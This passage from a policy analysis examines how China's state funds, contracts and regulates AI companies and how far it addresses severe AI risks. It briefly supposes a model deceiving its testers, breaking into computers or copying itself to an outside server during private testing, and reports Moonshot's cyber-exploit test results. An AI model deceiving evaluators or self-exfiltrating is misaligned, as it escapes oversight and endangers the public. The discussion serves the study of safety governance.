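A full refund plus 4 million would total 24 million yuan, more than twice the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law. For a company with large government contracts, the state's contract penalties may therefore be a stronger deterrent than its regulatory fines.

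### Did police data help facial recognition companies?

Government contracts may also give companies access to data, which complicates the view that companies strictly comply. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They compared contracts from police agencies that could collect a lot of surveillance video with contracts from agencies that could collect less. Companies that won the data-rich contracts later developed more commercial software, and the economists concluded that access to government data was part of the reason.

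Cheng and Lim doubt that companies can use police data so freely. They examined a contract between Yitu, a facial recognition company, and a railway police department in Nanjing. Yitu had to hand over the source code and documents it had written for the project without keeping copies, return the police's data and delete it from its own systems. Companies can train on public, artificial or privately owned data instead. Cheng and Lim suggest that government contracts lead to more patents because they pay companies to adapt their products to demanding tasks.

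Their explanation accounts for why police contracts in general might encourage innovation. It explains less well why contracts with more data had a larger effect, since companies with data-poor contracts also got paid and had to adapt their products. It would explain the difference only if the agencies with more video also placed larger or more difficult orders.

The contract evidence is also limited. Cheng and Lim discuss only two contracts in detail, and the Huawei one does not involve facial recognition. Contracts also show what a company promised, which may differ from what it did. Cheng and Lim found no conclusive evidence of undisclosed data-sharing, but they acknowledge that it is possible. Even a company that fully obeyed the Yitu contract would keep what its engineers had learned from working with police video.

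Government data may well have helped these companies, as the economists argue, and contracts may tightly restrict its use, as Cheng and Lim argue. But the more the data benefited commercial products, the more reason there is to ask whether companies followed those restrictions.

### Subsidised training data

Local governments also help companies obtain training data that should pass a security assessment more easily. Shanghai's 2023 measures called for an alliance of data suppliers, protection for the intellectual property in datasets and a special section for training data on the Shanghai Data Exchange. The city now offers vouchers for buying datasets, and applicants have to promise that the data meets an industry standard on building datasets and infringes nobody's rights. Jiangsu refunds up to half the cost of buying or building high-quality datasets, to a maximum of 1 million yuan.

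A company that uses such a dataset might also avoid a copyright dispute. But none of these policies exempts subsidised data from the ordinary checks, so calling the data "state-approved" would be too strong.

The subsidies might make Chinese models more politically uniform if companies replaced large parts of their training data with datasets that officials had vetted. So far the vouchers seem to have more ordinary purposes. The examples in Shanghai's application form are medical literature, CT scans and captioned pictures of landscapes. Cheng and Lim note that DeepSeek trains on publicly available web data and public datasets. Filters and keyword lists probably do far more than vouchers to shape what a Chinese chatbot will say about politics.

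### Trial rules for robotaxis and drones

Local governments have given some AI companies early permission to operate in fields where national rules were missing or incomplete. Cheng and Lim describe three cases:

| Company and place | What local officials allowed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Wuhan | Paid driverless taxis on public roads from 2022, without a national law on liability | Over 400 taxis by 2024; one hit a pedestrian that year |
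| Meituan, Shenzhen | Commercial drone delivery trials from 2021, under vague local guidelines | National aviation approval in 2023 |
| JD.com, Shaanxi | Drone delivery tests across the province from 2017 | National aviation regulator made it the lead company in an official pilot in 2018 |

Cheng and Lim call this selective enforcement. The term fits only partly, because officials can't enforce a national rule that doesn't exist yet. In all three cases, local officials allowed something new before the central government had settled how to regulate it. This gave the companies a head start and national regulators some experience, but the public bore part of the risk.

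The Wuhan collision led to renewed scrutiny of safety procedures and insurance. We can't tell from one collision whether the trial was too risky. We would need the trial's accident rate per kilometre and the rate for human drivers on the same roads, and Cheng and Lim give neither.

For generative AI, local governments have promised similar flexibility but shown few results. Shanghai said in 2023 that it would explore new forms of regulation in its AI clusters. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) called for "inclusive supervision" of training data and a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new practices under official supervision. The plan doesn't list any rule that companies in the sandbox could ignore. It also expanded censorship by putting the city's cyberspace office and police in charge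 of building an AI system to screen online content.

A city has much less room to experiment with chatbots than with drones, because it can't waive the national filing requirement for chatbots. As a result, a local government can let a driverless car onto a public road more easily than it can let a company offer an unfiled chatbot to the public.

### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim argue that the Chinese state steers private AI companies mainly through minority stakes, financial incentives and demanding contracts, and that companies help shape the rules they follow. On this view, the relationship is more cooperative than the usual picture of an autocratic state giving orders suggests.

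The ownership data covers 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. The state owned an average of 6.17% of each company in December 2024. Ten of the 15 had no state shareholding, and the average falls to 3.6% without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, which was 41.6% state-owned.

These figures understate the state's presence because Cheng and Lim generally counted only shares in the parent company. The China Internet Investment Fund often buys into subsidiaries, so Tencent appears in the table with no state ownership even though the study describes the fund's stake in a Tencent subsidiary. The study's text also wrongly describes Hikvision as majority state-owned and lists only three companies with state shareholders, although the table shows five.

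The list of champions is also dated. It includes several facial recognition companies but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. State investors have bought into DeepSeek and Zhipu since the end of 2024, so a new list of the most important AI companies might show more state ownership.

Cheng and Lim say they did not try to measure outcomes. They don't compare how often companies with and without state shareholders break the rules, or how regulators punish them, so their study can't settle whether state stakes improve compliance.

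The evidence cited to show that regulators rely on incentives comes mostly from local subsidies, robotaxis and drones. The claim fits public chatbots less well, because a start-up that turns down Chongqing's 500,000 yuan incentive must still complete the filing.

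## Does the push for growth weaken AI safety governance?

The push for growth helped soften China's generative AI rules in 2023. Since then, regulators have mostly tightened control of content, even as governments have promoted AI harder. The state has done much less about severe risks, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that escapes human control. No fund, zone or subsidy appears to require companies to test for these risks.

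There are three main views of how growth and safety interact. The simplest is that officials soften safety rules that get in the way of growth. CSET's translators come close to this view when they doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard on such competitive companies. Singer and Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue for a second view, that the state tightens its rules when it feels technologically strong and loosens them when it feels behind. The third view, held by some Chinese scholars they cite, treats safety as part of industrial policy. On this view, AI Plus should "add" new capabilities and "subtract" unsafe practices, so the state has reason to pay for both.

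### How the 2023 rules changed

The softening of the Interim Measures is the best evidence for the first view. The CAC published a draft in April 2023 and the final version in July:

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covered developing generative AI products to serve the public, with no exemption for research | Exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
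| Security assessment | Required before any public launch | Required only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
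| Banned answers | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop them recurring | Providers must act promptly and report to the authorities, but have no deadline for retraining |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No separate fine |

Companies and scholars both pushed for these changes. Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied to soften the draft. Scholars held roundtables and proposed new wording. One of them, Zhang Linghan, later titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

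Some of the changes weakened safety only slightly. No developer could guarantee that everything in billions of pages of training data was true, so companies would have had to break the draft's rule or stay out of the market. The final version was stricter in one respect because it added a duty to report banned answers. The CAC relaxed its requirements on accuracy and procedure but kept its political demands, including the ban on content that violates "socialist core values."

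The research exemption matters more for severe risks. A model could deceive its testers or break into other computers while its developer was still testing it privately, and the Interim Measures would not apply. The 2026 ethics measures partly fill this gap by requiring reviews before projects start, but companies' own committees carry out most of these reviews.

The economic planners also gained influence over the rules. The NDRC signed the final version second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. According to Singer and Sheehan, signature order is one sign of a ministry's power in China. They also describe a newer procedure that gives growth a formal place in the drafting of safety rules, because it has officials assess a proposed regulation's effects on the economy, and especially on business confidence.

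### Has the same thing happened since?

The closest recent parallel is the companion chatbot rules. Regulators dropped a requirement for a person to take over dangerous conversations, but they also strengthened the protections for children in the final version, so they did not simply give in to companies.

The lack of a comprehensive AI law has a less clear effect on safety governance. China put off plans for such a law during the slowdown after 2022 and still had none in early December 2026. The delay leaves companies with fewer duties than a strict law would, but a law written mainly to promote the industry could have weakened existing rules.

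Penalties, however, have increased. The Cybersecurity Law's new maximum fine for failing to stop banned content is 10 million yuan, 100 times the largest fine in the 2023 draft. Chongqing's binding content limits are also evidence that growth doesn't always take priority. The 2023 episode is therefore good evidence that the push for growth can soften rules, but not that it usually does.

### Carnegie's four periods

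Singer and Sheehan explain these reversals by dividing Chinese AI policy into four periods. They think the policy depends on how confident leaders feel about the country's technology and how well the economy is doing.

| Period | Technological confidence | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | China sees itself as catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
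| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Algorithm and deepfake rules, large fines for technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer generative AI rules |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unclear when they wrote in July 2025 |

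They say confidence and the economy moved together until 2025, when confidence rose while the economy stayed weak. Their figures fit this only loosely. Growth was healthy in the first period, when there were few rules, and very low in 2020, when the crackdown began. Confidence alone fits the first three periods better.

It also gives a clearer prediction for the fourth, that the state should have tightened its rules after DeepSeek's success. The state has largely done so for content. Labelling became compulsory in September 2025, and higher fines followed in January 2026 and the companion rules in July. The CAC penalised even ByteDance's products.

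The draft export controls of October 2026 also suggest that the Chinese government thinks its AI is worth protecting. They would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, which a government would have less reason to do if it thought its AI was second-rate. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say China used to depend on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect.

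But confidence is hard to measure separately from the policies it is supposed to explain. In 2026 China's leaders could have drawn confidence from the popularity of Chinese open models or worried about the shortage of advanced chips. Inferring their confidence from new rules does not test the theory that confidence leads to new rules. The theory also rests on only four periods, and Singer and Sheehan chose the dates after seeing what happened in most of them.

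Another explanation is that regulators act once a product reaches enough people. Recommendation algorithms already had hundreds of millions of users when the CAC regulated them, and companion chatbots were spreading before it wrote rules for them. Regulation would then have followed much the same sequence whether leaders felt strong or weak.

The April 2023 draft fits neither explanation well. Confidence was low, and few people in China could yet use a domestic chatbot of this kind. The CAC seems to have proposed strict content rules because controlling content is its job, and other parts of the state then restrained it. Who takes part in drafting a rule may therefore matter as much as the national mood.

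Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user while a forbidden post can reach millions. If so, some of the softening after 2023 reflected a lower estimate of the political danger and had little to do with growth.

The four periods don't include a newer pressure, the fear that AI will put people out of work. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise in this fear over the past two years, and it has apparently reached senior party officials. Unemployment gives leaders an economic reason to slow some uses of AI, so a weak economy may no longer lead reliably to looser rules.

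### What does the state pay for?

The state does fund some work on severe risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested leading models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed its "red lines". But the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached the "yellow" level for biological and chemical risks, at which it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled release.

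Beijing's city authorities back an Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible but give no budget for the association.

Public money also pays for some of the standards and testing that companies use, including CAICT's work on ethics reviews and the planned national safety benchmark.

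None of these projects has a published funding figure that could be compared with spending on growth. Even with full budgets, analysts would have to separate safety research from other work, because Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models as well as testing other people's. Counting everything it spends as safety research would greatly overstate spending on safety.

Haizhu awards up to 1 million yuan for filing a generative AI service. If all 1,245 services filed by the end of October 2026 had earned that maximum, the awards would total about 1.2 billion yuan, or 2% of the 60 billion yuan national AI fund. The true figure must be far lower, since many places pay less or nothing. The awards are also for complying with content rules, not for safety research.

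The third view is therefore right that safety is part of industrial policy. It would be more convincing if its supporters could show how much funding safety gets.

### Who tests for severe risks?

A company can receive state investment, computing vouchers and a filing award without showing whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. Neither the NDRC's fund scores nor Shanghai's voucher audits cover this, and the national standard behind the filing procedure does not list loss of control as a risk.

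Two existing requirements come closer. Some high-risk projects need a second ethics review by outside experts, who could ask for tests for severe risks. Haizhu also limits some of its subsidies to applicants with no major safety accidents on record, but that condition takes effect only after an accident has happened.

Three cities' investment companies bought into Zhipu in 2025. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". TC260's safety framework warns about this kind of model, which improves itself with little human involvement. Nothing public suggests that the cities asked for tests of this risk when they invested, though they could have written such a condition into the contract as easily as a reinvestment requirement.

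A local government may have little reason to require safety tests from the AI companies it funds. If Hangzhou demanded expensive biological-risk tests and Chengdu did not, a start-up could take Chengdu's money instead. The harm from a dangerous model would also fall mostly outside the city that funded it. A national requirement would avoid both problems, and the NDRC could introduce one through its scoring of funds.

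Foreign governments have tested at least one Chinese model themselves. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, evaluated Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, and found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports, however, that it completed a simulated attack on a network. The institutes ran the evaluation around the time of the model's release, so a government can do useful tests without delaying a launch for long.

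### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model on its own initiative, as far as the public record shows. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights for anyone to download by 4 November.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's engineers noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as they trained it further. They traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

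Moonshot then compared the result with a similar version trained without the removal. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The models received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| With the security material | 90.5% | 9.5% |
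| Released version, without it | 81.0% | 19.0% |

Removing the security material doubled the model's failure rate but left it a very capable hacking tool. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%. On these figures, the new training would have added 57.5 percentage points, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

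Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Judging risk relative to closed models is reasonable for a single release, but it allows open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as closed ones do so first.

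A Chinese rule probably did not prompt the change. The most relevant one is the draft export catalogue, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering software flaws. The commerce and science ministries published it on 16 October, only eight days before the launch, and Moonshot would have needed much longer to remove data from two stages of training and compare the results. Officials may have warned the company earlier, but neither Baptista nor Maier reports this.

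The catalogue was also still a draft, open for comment until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that companies must register certain exports in advance while the final version is pending. It is unclear whether publishing a model counts as such an export. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), technology already in the public domain through open source is exempt. A company might argue that publishing its weights makes them exempt, while a regulator might reply that the weights were not yet public when the company decided to publish them.

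The draft would control exports, so even if the ministries adopt it unchanged, it would do little about what a company offers inside China. Much of it is also meant to protect state secrets and China's technological lead rather than to prevent harm.

Moonshot's decision is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether the push for growth overrides safety. The company kept the coding skills its customers pay for, so it may have lost few sales. We would learn more from seeing whether a Chinese developer delayed a profitable model that posed a severe risk.

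### The risk clause of October 2026

The party and the cabinet addressed AI risk in one sentence of their October guidelines, at the end of the item on AI Plus in the full text carried by Wallstreetcn. They told officials to build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable", in Reuters' translation.

Suppose a developer finds during private tests that its model has copied itself to an outside server. Under a working system, the developer would have to report this, someone would warn other companies with similar models, and an official would have the power to order the model shut down. The CAC's existing power to suspend public chatbots would not cover this model because it is not public.

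The sentence specifies no ministry, deadline or budget, and Xi had already used almost exactly these words at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Repeating them in such a senior document confirms that the leadership approves of the idea, but also suggests that officials had not finished building the system 18 months later.

Another item in the guidelines calls for stronger governance of AI and biology. It also directs regulators to make fewer on-site inspections and rely more on data. That could free inspectors from routine visits, but the data companies supply may not reveal dangers they have missed or hidden.

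By early December 2026, no public document appeared to set up the monitoring system or put anyone in charge of it. But eight weeks is a short time for a new national system, and the export draft is at least a related step. The commerce ministry justified the draft partly by the risk of losing control over technologies.

Meanwhile, official language about severe risks has become stronger. On 16 November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

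China's government has shown no sign of accepting an AI slowdown. In September the foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, as "fearmongering". But Amodei had combined it with a call for tighter chip controls on China, so the reaction is weak evidence of the government's view of slowdowns in general. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, finds that much of China's technology and policy community is sceptical of the idea but does not reject it outright. Some influential members have privately expressed interest in it as severe risks grow.

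Emergency response now also has an international side. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though neither agreed to slow anything down. In November President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short account of the meeting added little detail. The channel will work only if officials in Beijing hear about an incident in time, and if the model is still in private testing, they depend on the company to tell them.
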